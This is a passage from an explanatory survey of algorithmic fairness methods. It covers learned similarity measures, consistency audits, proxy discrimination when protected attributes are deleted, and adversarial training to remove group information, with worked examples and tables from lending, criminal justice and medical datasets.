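Most of the improvement came from SenSR, since the earlier measure did nearly as well. Mukherjee and colleagues used income rather than human judgment to decide who was similar. They counted a man and a woman as comparable if both earned more than $50,000 or both earned less. A woman earning $45,000 and a man earning $55,000 therefore counted as dissimilar, even if they did the same work and her employer underpaid her.

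Fleisher also worries that insensitivity training would count a form of affirmative action as unfair. If a model must give the same answer whenever someone's race changes, it can't add points to a Black applicant's test score to offset a disadvantage. Yet Dwork and colleagues designed individual fairness so that a similarity measure could take race into account.

### Matching people across groups

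Other researchers use judgments about pairs without turning them into distances. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) and *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) both take this approach. Lahoti and colleagues ask only which people are equally deserving, and link each such pair in a network.

Comparisons across groups are the hardest to make, and even well-meaning judges may fall back on common prejudices. So Lahoti and colleagues also propose ranking each group separately and linking people with the same rank. In their example of academic hiring, successful researchers in programming languages usually have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning, so a recruiter could rank each field separately and link the top tenth of one with the top tenth of the other.

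The next step gives each person i new coordinates, z_i, chosen to minimise

(1 − γ) Σ ‖z_i − z_j‖² · W_ij + γ Σ ‖z_i − z_j‖² · F_ij.

Here W_ij is large if two people have similar data, F_ij is 1 if the judges linked them and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the weight of the judgments. A further condition prevents everyone from being mapped to the same point. Any ordinary model can then learn from the new coordinates. The judges need to assess only a sample of the people in the training data.

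In one experiment, Lahoti and colleagues trained a model to predict which of about 2,000 US communities were violent. They linked communities as similar if residents had given them similar safety ratings on a review website. According to the crime data, 35% of the communities with a white majority were violent, compared with 86% of the others. Even so, the model labelled nearly equal shares of the two groups as violent, and lost some accuracy. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that residents tend to think well of their own neighbourhoods, which may have biased the ratings in favour of African-American ones.

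In a second experiment, Lahoti and colleagues ranked Black defendants and other defendants separately by their COMPAS scores and linked people with equal ranks. The model again made positive predictions at nearly equal rates for the two groups, although police had rearrested 55% of the Black defendants and 41% of the others. This result follows almost directly from the links. If the riskiest tenth of one group must receive the same treatment as the riskiest tenth of the other, and so on down the ranks, the two groups' overall rates have to match. Lahoti and colleagues say they treat people with equal ranks as equally deserving, whatever their true risk. This is a form of the "we're all equal" assumption, and anyone who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept the links.

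Even judgments about a small sample can help a lot. With ratings for only 10% of the communities in the training data, the model's agreement with the residents' judgments was 59%, compared with 68% when it had all the ratings. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) extends a partial set of similarities across data that form a network, such as users of a website. It alternates between training a model on the known similarities and using the model to guess new ones. It takes the underlying similarity measure as given, so any mistake in that measure would spread to the new guesses.

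### What real judges do

It is less clear how well these methods work with actual human judgments. For *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury. Each participant read about the demographics and criminal histories of the same 200 defendants, rated how likely each was to reoffend within two years, and decided whether to grant bail. The 20 participants who passed attention checks and took at least 45 minutes predicted reoffending correctly 62.4% of the time.

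Wang and colleagues treated defendants with similar ratings as similar people, rather than asking anyone to compare two defendants. They argue that ratings of single cases are easier to find in existing records. They used three standard methods to learn measures from 140 defendants and tested the measures on the other 60. The learned measures predicted the participants' ratings only slightly better than simple distances between the defendants' data, but were clearly better at identifying which of two defendants was more like a third. In a separate test on COMPAS's own scores, learning reduced the share of wrong comparisons from 40% to 38%, or from 35% to 30% when the scores were further apart.

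The participants also disagreed about whether to grant bail at a given level of risk. On average, they granted it to 19% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but one participant granted it to 77% and others to none. Ilvento's assumption that all arbiters agree looks unrealistic for decisions like these.

The study provides little evidence about whether such a measure would protect a group. Wang and colleagues did not test whether their measure placed Black and white defendants closer together. They also paid participants a bonus for each bail decision that matched the defendant's later record, which rewarded them for predicting the record rather than for judging who deserved the same treatment.

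Real judges also make mistakes. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, allow for this and use only Ilvento's easy questions. When a judge has to say whether person i is more like j or k, they assume that

P(the judge picks k) = exp(d²(i, j)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))].

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for noisy comparisons. If j and k are equally far from i, the judge is equally likely to pick either. If the squared distances are 2 for j and 1 for k, the judge picks k, the closer person, 73% of the time. An algorithm makes a rough estimate of the measure from all the answers, then adjusts it in small steps to make those answers more likely. Olson and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the estimate approaches the true measure as the number of people grows.

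They tested this with simulated judges, whose answers came from a "true" measure generated at random for each dataset. Models trained to be fair by the estimated measure were almost exactly as fair by the true one, with differences below 1%. However, the tests used about half of all possible questions. For the artificial datasets of 120 people, that means some 840,000 answers, far more than any real panel could give. The results also show only that the method can recover a measure, not that using the measure would narrow a gap between groups.

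### Checking a model person by person

Once there is a similarity measure, the Lipschitz condition can identify pairs of people whom a model treats too differently, but it doesn't show which of the two received the unusual result. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* instead compares each person's prediction with a weighted average for similar people. If a bank gives an applicant a 40% chance of a loan and similar applicants average 70%, the applicant's score is the difference, 0.3. Penalising high scores during training made predictions more consistent. In the COMPAS data, the average difference between comparable defendants' predictions fell from 28 percentage points to 9 under the strongest penalty.

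A low score does not prove fair treatment. An applicant with a 50% chance scores 0 if they have two equally close neighbours, one with a 10% chance and one with a 90% chance, because the differences cancel out. Someone with no similar neighbours also scores 0, and a quarter of the people tested in one small medical dataset had none. According to the paper, a model can be consistent for individuals and still produce systematic gaps between groups.

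In 2025, Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu proposed more detailed measures of consistency for yes-or-no decisions. The simple measure compares each decision with the average decision for the person's nearest neighbours, then averages the results over everyone. If 990 of 1,000 applicants get the same answer as all their neighbours and ten get the opposite answer, overall consistency is 99%, and the ten are easy to miss. A bank that lends to the whole high-credit cluster and nobody else scores 100%, despite the 80-point gap between the groups. So does a bank that refuses everyone. Similarly, when Lahoti and colleagues ran a test on artificial data, a rival method got the best consistency score by accepting virtually everyone.

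Different consistency scores may identify different people as inconsistently treated. On the COMPAS data, *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* found almost no correlation in many cases between its scores and those of Waller and colleagues. One reason is that its scores use probabilities, while theirs use final decisions. If the cut-off is 50%, an applicant at 49% whose neighbours are all at 51% is almost perfectly consistent when judged by probabilities but completely inconsistent when judged by decisions.

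Ben-David and colleagues argue that finite evidence should be enough to show any failure of individual fairness. Two people are enough to show a violation of the Lipschitz condition, as when a refused applicant points to a similar applicant who got the loan. Two such cases can't show a violation of statistical parity, which concerns the rates in the whole group. They also want a notion of individual fairness to rank some outcomes above others, such as a loan above a refusal, which the Lipschitz condition doesn't do.

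When each violation has a direction, an auditor can identify who was treated worse in each unfair pair and add up the harm by group. If 100 pairs violate the condition and a member of the protected group is treated worse in 90 of them, the auditor has evidence of a pattern as well as 100 individual complaints. But this works only if the similarity measure detects the violations. In the original loan example, no pair violates the condition, so the auditor would find no harm.

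### A bias that all the judges share

One way to deal with unreliable judges is to average the answers of many. Fleisher objects that this removes noise but not a bias the judges share. Psychologists have found that people can make biased judgments about race and gender without knowing it, so Ilvento's arbiter, who has no explicit biases, may still have implicit ones.

Suppose an unbiased judge would place two applicants, one from the protected group and one from outside it, 0.05 apart. Five judges assess them, and all five unknowingly add 0.20 to the distance between any member of the protected group and anyone outside it. Each judge also makes a random error.

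| Judge | Unbiased distance | Shared bias | Random error | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.05 | +0.20 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | +0.20 | +0.05 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.05 | +0.20 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.05 | +0.20 | +0.05 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.05 | +0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |

The random errors cancel out, but the bias remains, and adding more judges who share it would not remove it. The two applicants' chances may now differ by 25 percentage points instead of 5. The effect on the whole group is just as large. If the two groups had the same pattern of relevant features, an unbiased measure would permit no gap between them, but this one permits a gap of 20 points. Ilvento's precaution against overestimating distances does not help, because it only keeps the estimates below the distances the arbiter believes are correct.

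Some philosophers and psychologists suspect that what looks like implicit bias is explicit prejudice that people hide. Fleisher replies that hidden prejudice would distort a similarity measure just as much.

Despite these problems, Fleisher doesn't give up on human judgment, which moral philosophy also needs. Philosophers check their intuitions about particular cases against general principles and theories. Fleisher suggests that anyone who uses a learned measure should likewise check the results with group tests, which can reveal biases that show up only in the aggregate. If a bank made full use of the leeway in the example, no pair of applicants would violate the learned measure, but a count of approvals would reveal the 20-point gap.

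The count would not show whether the gap came from the judges' bias or from a real difference between the groups. To find out, a regulator could give judges the same files under different names and see whether their answers changed. This would reveal bias in how the judges read the files, but not earlier bias that affected what the files contain, such as a credit score lowered by years of unfair refusals.

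## Does deleting the protected attribute help?

The simplest way to stop a model from discriminating by race or sex is to leave that attribute out of its inputs. Researchers call this "fairness through unawareness" or "blindness". In US lending it is often almost required. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, note that the federal consumer finance regulator requires creditors to treat applicants fairly without collecting or using information about race, religion, national origin or sex.

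Deleting the protected attribute prevents its direct use, because a model that never receives applicants' race cannot give different answers to two applicants who differ only in race. Deletion is also easy to check, since it requires only reading the list of inputs, not a similarity measure or statistics about groups. Any rule based on the remaining features would approve both groups at the same rate if those features carried no information about race, even in combination, but in practice they almost always carry some.

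### How weak clues add up

Redundant encoding, the presence of the protected attribute in other features, does not require any single revealing feature. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and a bank has 25 features that each point to a person's true group 60% of the time. Each is only slightly better than tossing a coin. But if the features err independently of one another, a majority vote among them is right about 85% of the time:

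P(at least 13 of 25 are right) = Σ C(25, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(25−k) ≈ 0.85,

where k runs from 13 to 25. With five such features the vote is right 68% of the time, and with 101 it is right about 98% of the time.

The errors tend to cancel out, while the slight lean towards the correct group builds up. Each feature multiplies the odds of the group it points to by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If 15 features point to one group and 10 to the other, five remain after the rest cancel, giving odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, in favour of the first group. Real features overlap, so they add less than this, and 25 features that all reflect the same fact about a person are no better than one.

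Some features reveal the protected attribute only in combination. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, imagine a boys' school that began to admit girls in a particular year. Once enough women have graduated, attendance alone reveals little about a person's sex. Age alone also reveals little. But anyone who attended the school and is old enough to have left before that year must be a man.

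Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, found a similar combination in a set of German credit records, where none of the single women had borrowed to buy a car. In their example, a model rates an applicant, Yahya, a good risk for reasons that include being single and wanting a car loan. The reasons don't mention sex, but they could apply only to a man. Sonna and Grastien prove that whenever such a proxy exists, one can write two rules that give every real person the same answer, though only one of them uses sex. Someone who checked only the list of inputs would reject that rule and accept the other.

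### Attributes recovered from other data

Dwork and colleagues cite an informal study, nicknamed "Gaydar", which predicted whether a man was interested in men from the stated sexual preferences of his male Facebook friends. They add that when other data encode a protected attribute in this way, the effect can be discriminatory even if nobody knows the encoding exists.

American lenders need to know borrowers' race to test their models for discrimination, but are wary of asking. Many therefore rely on redundant encoding and estimate race from surnames and addresses. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) learned this for *The Fair Lending Model* by interviewing people who do this work.

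Medical data can be even more revealing. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained a model to tell patients' sex from chest X-rays. Given one man's X-ray and one woman's, it correctly identified which was which 99.8% of the time. Text can also reveal protected attributes. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), a simple program using only word frequencies guessed patients' race better than chance from computer-written hospital summaries, most of which rarely mentioned race. The likely clues were other illnesses, medications and patterns of care. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, found that even small models can often infer Reddit users' age and gender from their writing, though personality is harder to detect.

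High accuracy figures can mislead, though. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), the language model Claude predicted the race of online writers from a single post with 79% accuracy. But 79% of the writers were white, so always predicting "white" would have been just as accurate. Claude correctly identified 96% of the white writers and did little better than chance on everyone else. A bank also has far more information about a customer than a single post contains.

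Inference from proxies is least reliable for people who are not typical of their group. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading language models on writing whose style did not fit the author's age, and the models misjudged the age. A rule that discriminates through proxies will therefore harm some people outside the protected group who resemble its members, and miss some people who belong to it.

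### The remaining features take over

Deletion also changes how much weight a model gives to everything else. Suppose a bank trains a model to imitate its loan officers, who scored applicants by the formula

score = X + 2Z.

X measures an applicant's finances. Z is 1 for members of the majority and 0 for members of the protected group, so the officers gave the majority two extra points. The two groups are the same size. X has a variance of 1 within each group, and its average is 1 higher for the majority. The majority's average score is therefore 3 points higher, with 1 point from finances and 2 from favouritism.

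The bank deletes Z and fits the best straight line to the officers' scores using X alone. The weight on X is its covariance with the score, divided by its variance:

- Var(X) = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, where 0.25 comes from the difference between the groups.
- Cov(X, Z) = 0.25.
- Cov(X, score) = Var(X) + 2 · Cov(X, Z) = 1.75.
- Weight on X = 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4.

The weight on X rises from 1 to 1.4 because a high X now also indicates that the applicant belongs to the majority and received the bonus. The group gap improves from 3 points to 1.4, but finances account for only 1 point of the remaining gap. The other 0.4 is favouritism that now appears to be part of the financial assessment.

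The change also affects comparisons within a group. Two members of the protected group whose finances differ by one unit used to get scores one point apart and now get scores 1.4 points apart. If the similarity measure allows one point of difference per unit of X, the new model breaks the Lipschitz condition even for pairs like this, whereas the loan officers' scores never did. A regression that included Z would have found the correct weight of 1 on X.

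The amount of favouritism that remains after the attribute is deleted depends on how well the other features predict the group. In the next table, the two-point bonus stays the same while the difference between the groups' finances varies.

| Difference in average X | Gap before deletion | Gap due to finances | Gap after deletion | Share of favouritism that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 20% |
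| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 5.6 | 80% |

In a linear regression with any number of features, the share of the bonus that survives equals the share of the variation in Z that those features explain. The 25 weak clues together explain about 51% of that variation, so they would preserve about one point of the two-point bonus.

Experiments by Ceccon and colleagues show the same pattern. They trained models without the protected attribute, both on the original records and on records changed to simulate prejudice against the disadvantaged group. In the Adult data, for instance, they relabelled women who earned more than $50,000 as low earners. They tested every model on unaltered records. The table shows how well the other features predicted the protected attribute (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) and the gap between the groups' true positive rates, before and after they relabelled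 all of the disadvantaged group's positive cases.

| Data | Deleted attribute | How well other features predict it | Gap with original records | Gap with prejudiced records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Adult | Marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Violent crime by community | Race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Adult | Sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Photographs of skin conditions | Skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
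| German credit | Age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| US employment survey | Race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Where other features revealed the protected attribute, the models reproduced much of the prejudice without receiving the attribute. In the COMPAS and employment data, the other features revealed it less clearly, so the models could not distinguish the groups as easily. The false records then lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate too, which kept the gap between the groups small.

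### When ignoring the group selects the wrong people

Besides being a source of prejudice, the deleted attribute can be information that a model needs to judge the protected group correctly. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a culture that steers its most talented students into engineering rather than finance. The employer in their example makes mistakes because it ignores who belongs to the group.

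Suppose there are 900 students in the majority and 100 in the protected group, and half of each group is talented. In the majority, 80% of the talented students and 20% of the others choose finance. In the protected group, the shares are reversed. Everyone else studies engineering.

| | Talented, finance | Less talented, finance | Talented, engineering | Less talented, engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
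| Majority | 360 | 90 | 90 | 360 |
| Protected group | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

Without data on group membership, a model estimates that 74% of finance students are talented, compared with 26% of engineering students, because most of the data comes from the majority. If an employer wants 500 people, the model recommends all the finance students. They make up half of each group, so statistical parity holds. But 80% of the recommended students from the majority are talented, compared with only 20% of those from the protected group.

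A model with access to group membership would select finance students from the majority and engineers from the protected group. It would find 400 talented people instead of 370, because it would select 40 from the protected group instead of ten. Deleting the attribute therefore harms the employer, though less than it harms the protected group's 40 talented engineers.

### Tests of deletion

The best-known comparison on practical problems is Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani's *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021). They studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or projects, using standard methods such as decision trees and logistic regression. They measured whether the model found the same share of the cases that needed attention in each group. Before any correction, the two groups' shares differed by 30% to 100%.

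| Task | Deleted attribute | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which people with mental health needs will go to jail (Kansas) | Race | Slightly less fair on average |
| Predict housing safety violations (San Jose) | Median income | None |
| Predict which pupils will drop out (El Salvador) | Age relative to school grade | Somewhat fairer, moderately less accurate |
| Predict which school projects will miss their funding goal (US) | Poverty level | Somewhat fairer |

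Even in the two cases where deleting the attribute helped, it did not close the gap. Lamba and colleagues included deletion because policymakers and students kept proposing it, despite its known weaknesses.

Later medical studies have also had mixed results. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (2023) compared models that help doctors decide how closely to monitor patients after surgery. A model without race and ethnicity missed a larger share of recurrences among minority patients than among white patients, and its risk estimates for minority patients were less accurate. Adding race and ethnicity improved both. But *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data* (2024) found that adding them to its best model improved neither the model's accuracy nor the reliability of its risk estimates. The effect of deletion evidently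 depends on the task, so a developer has to train the model with and without the attribute and compare the results.

Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, go further and recommend that developers start with every potentially relevant variable, including sensitive ones, because deleting variables early can hide patterns specific to a minority. Their argument is mathematical, and the mixed results above suggest it will not hold equally well everywhere.

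### How lenders look for proxies

If deleting the attribute is not enough, a natural next step is to find its proxies. According to Black and colleagues, lenders usually first ask whether each feature has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness, then check how strongly it correlates with race or sex. Many sort features into a green list for those with a defensible connection with credit, a yellow list for those that need more analysis, and a red list for those barred from models.

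If the finished model still harms one group much more than others, most lenders try removing one feature at a time and retraining. A few build thousands of alternative models and choose the fairest of those that perform nearly as well. Many firms keep demographic data away from the people who build the models, so that nobody can add race to one. As a result, the builders may know that they must change a model but not what was wrong with it.

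US law gives lenders little guidance on when a proxy is too strong to use. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) finds no clear legal test and suggests that lawmakers gradually develop caps on how much proxies may reveal. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, discuss a narrower proposal to reject a feature only if it still correlates with race after accounting for credit risk.

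Weerts and colleagues explain that British courts apply a strict test when deciding whether using a proxy counts as direct discrimination. In one case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The policy did not mention sex, but only men could be disadvantaged by it, so the courts treated it as direct discrimination. Few proxies in a lending model match a protected group so exactly.

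Weerts and colleagues also distinguish proxy capacity, which is how well a feature reveals the protected attribute, from proxy use, which is how much the feature influences the decision. An auditor needs to know both. A postcode in the bank's files may have high capacity but do no harm if the model doesn't use it.

Correlation is a poor measure of a feature's capacity to reveal group membership because it averages over everyone. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) instead divides a feature's values into bands and looks for the band with the largest share of group members. In one simulation, the feature's correlation with membership was only 0.02, but the group made up 86% of the people in one narrow band, compared with 20% of the population.

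Sharma's test flags a feature if the share in any band reaches a threshold T, which depends on the group's share of the population, π, and the strength of evidence required, B:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

B is how many times more common a band must be among members of the group than among other people. If B is 19, the threshold is 83% for a group that makes up 20% of the population and 37% for one that makes up 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would be much harder for the smaller group to reach, since the band would have to be 614 times more common among its members.

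Lenders who only estimate race need a lower threshold, because errors in the estimates can make a group's share of a band look smaller than it is. In Sharma's example, a band where 95% of people belong to the group appears to have only 86%. The test also doesn't work if a lender estimates race from postcodes and then applies the test to those same postcodes.

Auditors have to examine a model's behaviour to measure its use of proxies. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) proposes removing each feature in turn, measuring how much the disparity between groups changes, and testing whether the remaining disparity is larger than chance would explain. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) trains a second model to predict each person's group from explanations of the first model's decisions. This can reveal that the first model penalises a group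 through one feature and favours it through another, so that approval rates look equal.

### Removing proxies or adjusting them

A developer can remove proxies along with the protected attribute, which Wu and colleagues call suppression. How much this helps depends on how strong the proxies are. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the feature most closely correlated with marital status from the Adult data, the gaps between groups shrank considerably, but removing the strongest proxy for race from the employment survey hardly changed the gaps. Ceccon and colleagues suggest that developers publish a short profile of each dataset, covering proxies, prejudiced records and missing groups, to help meet the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires checks for bias in high-risk systems but does not specify how to do them.

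Sharma proposes keeping the feature but altering it. The length of a person's credit history, for example, helps predict repayment but also reveals age. If a lender counts every history longer than 20 years as 20 years, the feature still separates new borrowers from established ones but no longer singles out the oldest. Sharma automates this with a second model, which uses an applicant's other data to calculate a correction to the feature. The model learns to keep corrections as small as possible while lowering the protected group's share in the most revealing range of values. The lender needs the protected attribute to train this model, but not to make decisions.

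Sharma tried it on a model that predicts whether Californians earn more than $50,000. The census category "some other race" covered about 12% of people but 29% of those without a high school diploma, so the test flagged education as a proxy. One version of the correction reduced the highest share in any education band from 29% to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that education adds. Random noise reduced the share only to 20% and removed all of that added accuracy. The experiments measured proxy capacity and accuracy, so they don't show whether approval rates would move closer together. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which has applied for patents on some of these methods.

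The method also examines only one feature at a time, as Sharma acknowledges. Each of the 25 weak clues is 1.5 times more common in the group it points to, so all of them would pass even with B set as low as 3. Together, they still identify the group 85% of the time. An auditor can catch such combinations by training a model to predict the attribute from all the remaining features at once, as Ceccon and colleagues did.

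If that model succeeds, the developer can keep removing features until the model does no better than guessing. But many of those features may also predict repayment. In the loan officers' example, the only proxy is X, the measure of applicants' finances. Removing X would close the group gap, because the bank would then give every applicant the same score.

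## Can a model be trained to ignore the protected attribute?

A developer can train the model not to use what proxies reveal about group membership, instead of removing every proxy from the data. Whether this works depends on what "ignore" means, and people use the word in three ways.

| Meaning of "ignore" | How to check it | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't receive the attribute | Read the list of inputs | The same answer for people whose other data are identical |
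| Nobody can infer the attribute from the model's output or internal representation | Train a second model to guess it | Statistical parity |
| Changing the attribute alone doesn't change the decision | Change it and run the model again | Individual fairness between people who differ only in the attribute |

A representation is the list of numbers into which a model converts a person's data before it decides.

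Deleting the race column from the table a model reads ensures that changing race alone does not change its output. A model that reads CVs has no such column to delete, but names, pronouns and colleges can all indicate race or sex. Auditors therefore submit the same CV under different names and compare the outputs.

Statistical parity follows directly if the output reveals nothing about the group. In that case, for every group a,

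P(lend | group a) = P(lend).

The right-hand side is the same for every group, so the bank must lend to every group at the same rate.

The less the output reveals about someone's group, the smaller the gap can be. As with the credit clusters, the gap is twice the amount by which guessing someone's group from the output beats tossing a coin. If a bank lends to 60% of one group and 20% of another equally large group, guessing each person's group from the bank's decision will be right 70% of the time. That is 20 points better than a coin toss, or half the 40-point gap. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) proves a similar limit for representations. If the best possible guess from a representation is right 56% of the time, no decision based on it alone can produce a gap of more than 12 points.

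A model can hide the attribute in its output and still change its decision when the attribute changes. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, give a small example. A person's group, r, is 0 or 1, and a measured trait, u, is on average one point higher in group 1. An ordinary model estimates the chance of a good outcome as σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where σ turns any number into a probability. After training for parity, the model becomes

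σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6).

The negative weight on r cancels group 1's advantage in u, so the estimates have the same distribution in both groups. But a person with u = 1 now has an estimated chance of 77% in group 0 and 65% in group 1. The model achieves parity by using the attribute, so it would fail a test that changed only the attribute.

### Rewriting the data

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, proposed rewriting people's data so that the group disappears and as much as possible of everything else remains. An impartial party would do the rewriting, and a bank or employer would then decide from the new data. Their method has four steps:

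1. Create a set of prototypes, which are imaginary people with adjustable features.
2. Give each real person a probability of belonging to each prototype, with higher probabilities for closer ones. For person x and prototype v_k, this is exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ exp(−d(x, v_j)), where the sum runs over all the prototypes.
3. Give each prototype a score between 0 and 1. A person's prediction is the average of these scores, weighted by that person's probabilities.
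4. Adjust the prototypes and their scores to minimise A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y.

L_z measures how much the two groups' average probabilities differ, L_x measures how much of the original data is lost, and L_y measures how wrong the predictions are. The developer chooses the three weights A.

Suppose there are two prototypes, with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and members of each group have, on average, a 50% probability of belonging to each. The average prediction is then 0.55 in both groups. Different scores would change the average by the same amount in both groups.

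This guarantee depends on how the bank uses the probabilities. Suppose everyone in group A has a 50% probability of belonging to each of two prototypes, while half of group B certainly belongs to the first prototype and the other half to the second. Both groups still average 50% for each prototype. But if the bank sees the probabilities and accepts only people with more than 60% for the first prototype, it accepts nobody from group A and half of group B.

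In the Adult data, the groups' average probabilities differed by at most 0.0027 for each prototype. Zemel and colleagues also took a representation built for predicting income and used it to predict age. Compared with predicting age from the original data, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the gap between women and men shrank by more than 97%.

Their method can also weight features differently for each group. In the Adult data, it gave more weight to "never married" for women than for men. This helps when a feature means different things in different groups, as with the talented students who choose engineering in one culture and finance in another. But the impartial party must then know each new applicant's group to hide it.

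### Training against an adversary

Later methods use a second model, called the adversary, to predict the protected attribute from what the main model produces. Developers train the main model both to predict well and to make the adversary fail.

Neural networks learn by adjusting many internal numbers, called weights. The gradient shows how fast the error would grow if each weight increased, and ordinary training moves the weights the opposite way. Raff and Sylvester (2018), in *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, change one step of this process:

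1. The first layers of the network, the "trunk", turn a person's data into a representation.
2. One branch uses the representation to predict the outcome, and another uses it to predict the protected attribute.
3. Each branch adjusts its own weights to reduce its own errors.
4. The training algorithm multiplies the attribute branch's gradient by −1 before applying it to the trunk. The trunk therefore changes in ways that make the attribute harder to predict.

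Rewarding the whole network for wrong guesses about the attribute would not be enough. The network could learn to identify everyone's race and then reverse its answer in the last step, which would leave race in the representation for the other branch to use.

Training a model to ignore one protected attribute can widen the gap between groups that differ in another. In hospital data on diabetes, Raff and Sylvester found that training a model to ignore only race raised the gap between women and men from 4.6 to 7.1 percentage points. Training it to ignore only sex raised the gap between races from 4.2 to 7.9 points. Training it to ignore both brought both gaps below half a point but lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 59.8%.

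The network behind Raff and Sylvester's best result on the Adult data had almost certainly learned to predict a low income for everyone. It showed no gap between women and men and complete consistency between similar people, with an accuracy of 75.43%. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) reports that only 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women in these data earn more than $50,000. That is about 24.6% of everyone, so a model that always predicted a low income would be right about 75.4% of the time. Raff and Sylvester kept the version of each model with the smallest gap, which favours a model that treats everyone identically.

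Zhang and colleagues' adversary sees only the main model's output, so their method aims directly at parity in the decisions. Let L_P be the main model's error, L_A the adversary's error, and ∇ the gradient with respect to the main model's weights. At each step, the weights move in the direction opposite to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A.

The first term improves the predictions. The middle term, the projection, removes the part of the first term that lies along the adversary's gradient, because that part could help the adversary. The last term makes the adversary's guesses worse, and α sets the strength of this term.

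Suppose the main model has two weights. Raising the first by a small unit increases the main model's error by 3 and the adversary's by 1. Raising the second by the same amount increases the main model's error by 4 and doesn't change the adversary's.

| Update, with α = 1 | Change in first weight | Change in second weight | Effect on the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | −3 | −4 | Helps it |
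| Without the projection | −2 | −4 | Still helps it |
| Full rule | +1 | −4 | Hurts it |

The full rule still improves the predictions, because the gain from the second weight outweighs the loss from the first.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the model's output does not help even the strongest possible adversary predict the protected attribute, the output is independent of the attribute, and parity holds. Any relationship between the two would improve such an adversary's predictions.

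The same method can be used to equalize error rates if the adversary also receives the true outcome as input. The main model is then trained so that its prediction adds no information about the protected attribute beyond what the true outcome provides. On the Adult data, this brought women's and men's error rates close together, and overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

| Error | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
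|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earner predicted to earn over $50,000 | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earner predicted to earn less | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The new model correctly identified 327 of the 590 high-earning women in the test data, only two more than before. Their error rate matched the men's mainly because the model missed 222 more high-earning men.

### What a fresh classifier could recover

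The proof assumes the strongest possible adversary, but developers train against one particular adversary. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested whether defeating that adversary is enough to remove the protected attribute.

They trained small neural networks on about 160,000 tweets at a time. One task was to predict whether a tweet had originally contained a positive or negative emoji, and another was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. For race they used the DIAL dataset, whose race labels were inferred from each author's location and words. For gender and age they used the PAN16 dataset, which was labelled by hand. Each attribute had two equally common values, so random guesses would be right half the time.

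During training, gradient reversal reduced the adversary's accuracy to about 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier, which they called the attacker, on its representations. The attacker had the same design as the adversary and was trained on the same tweets.

| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker's accuracy, adversary in training | Group gap the attacker's guesses could produce |
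|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 12 points |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 26 points |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 17 points |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 15 points |

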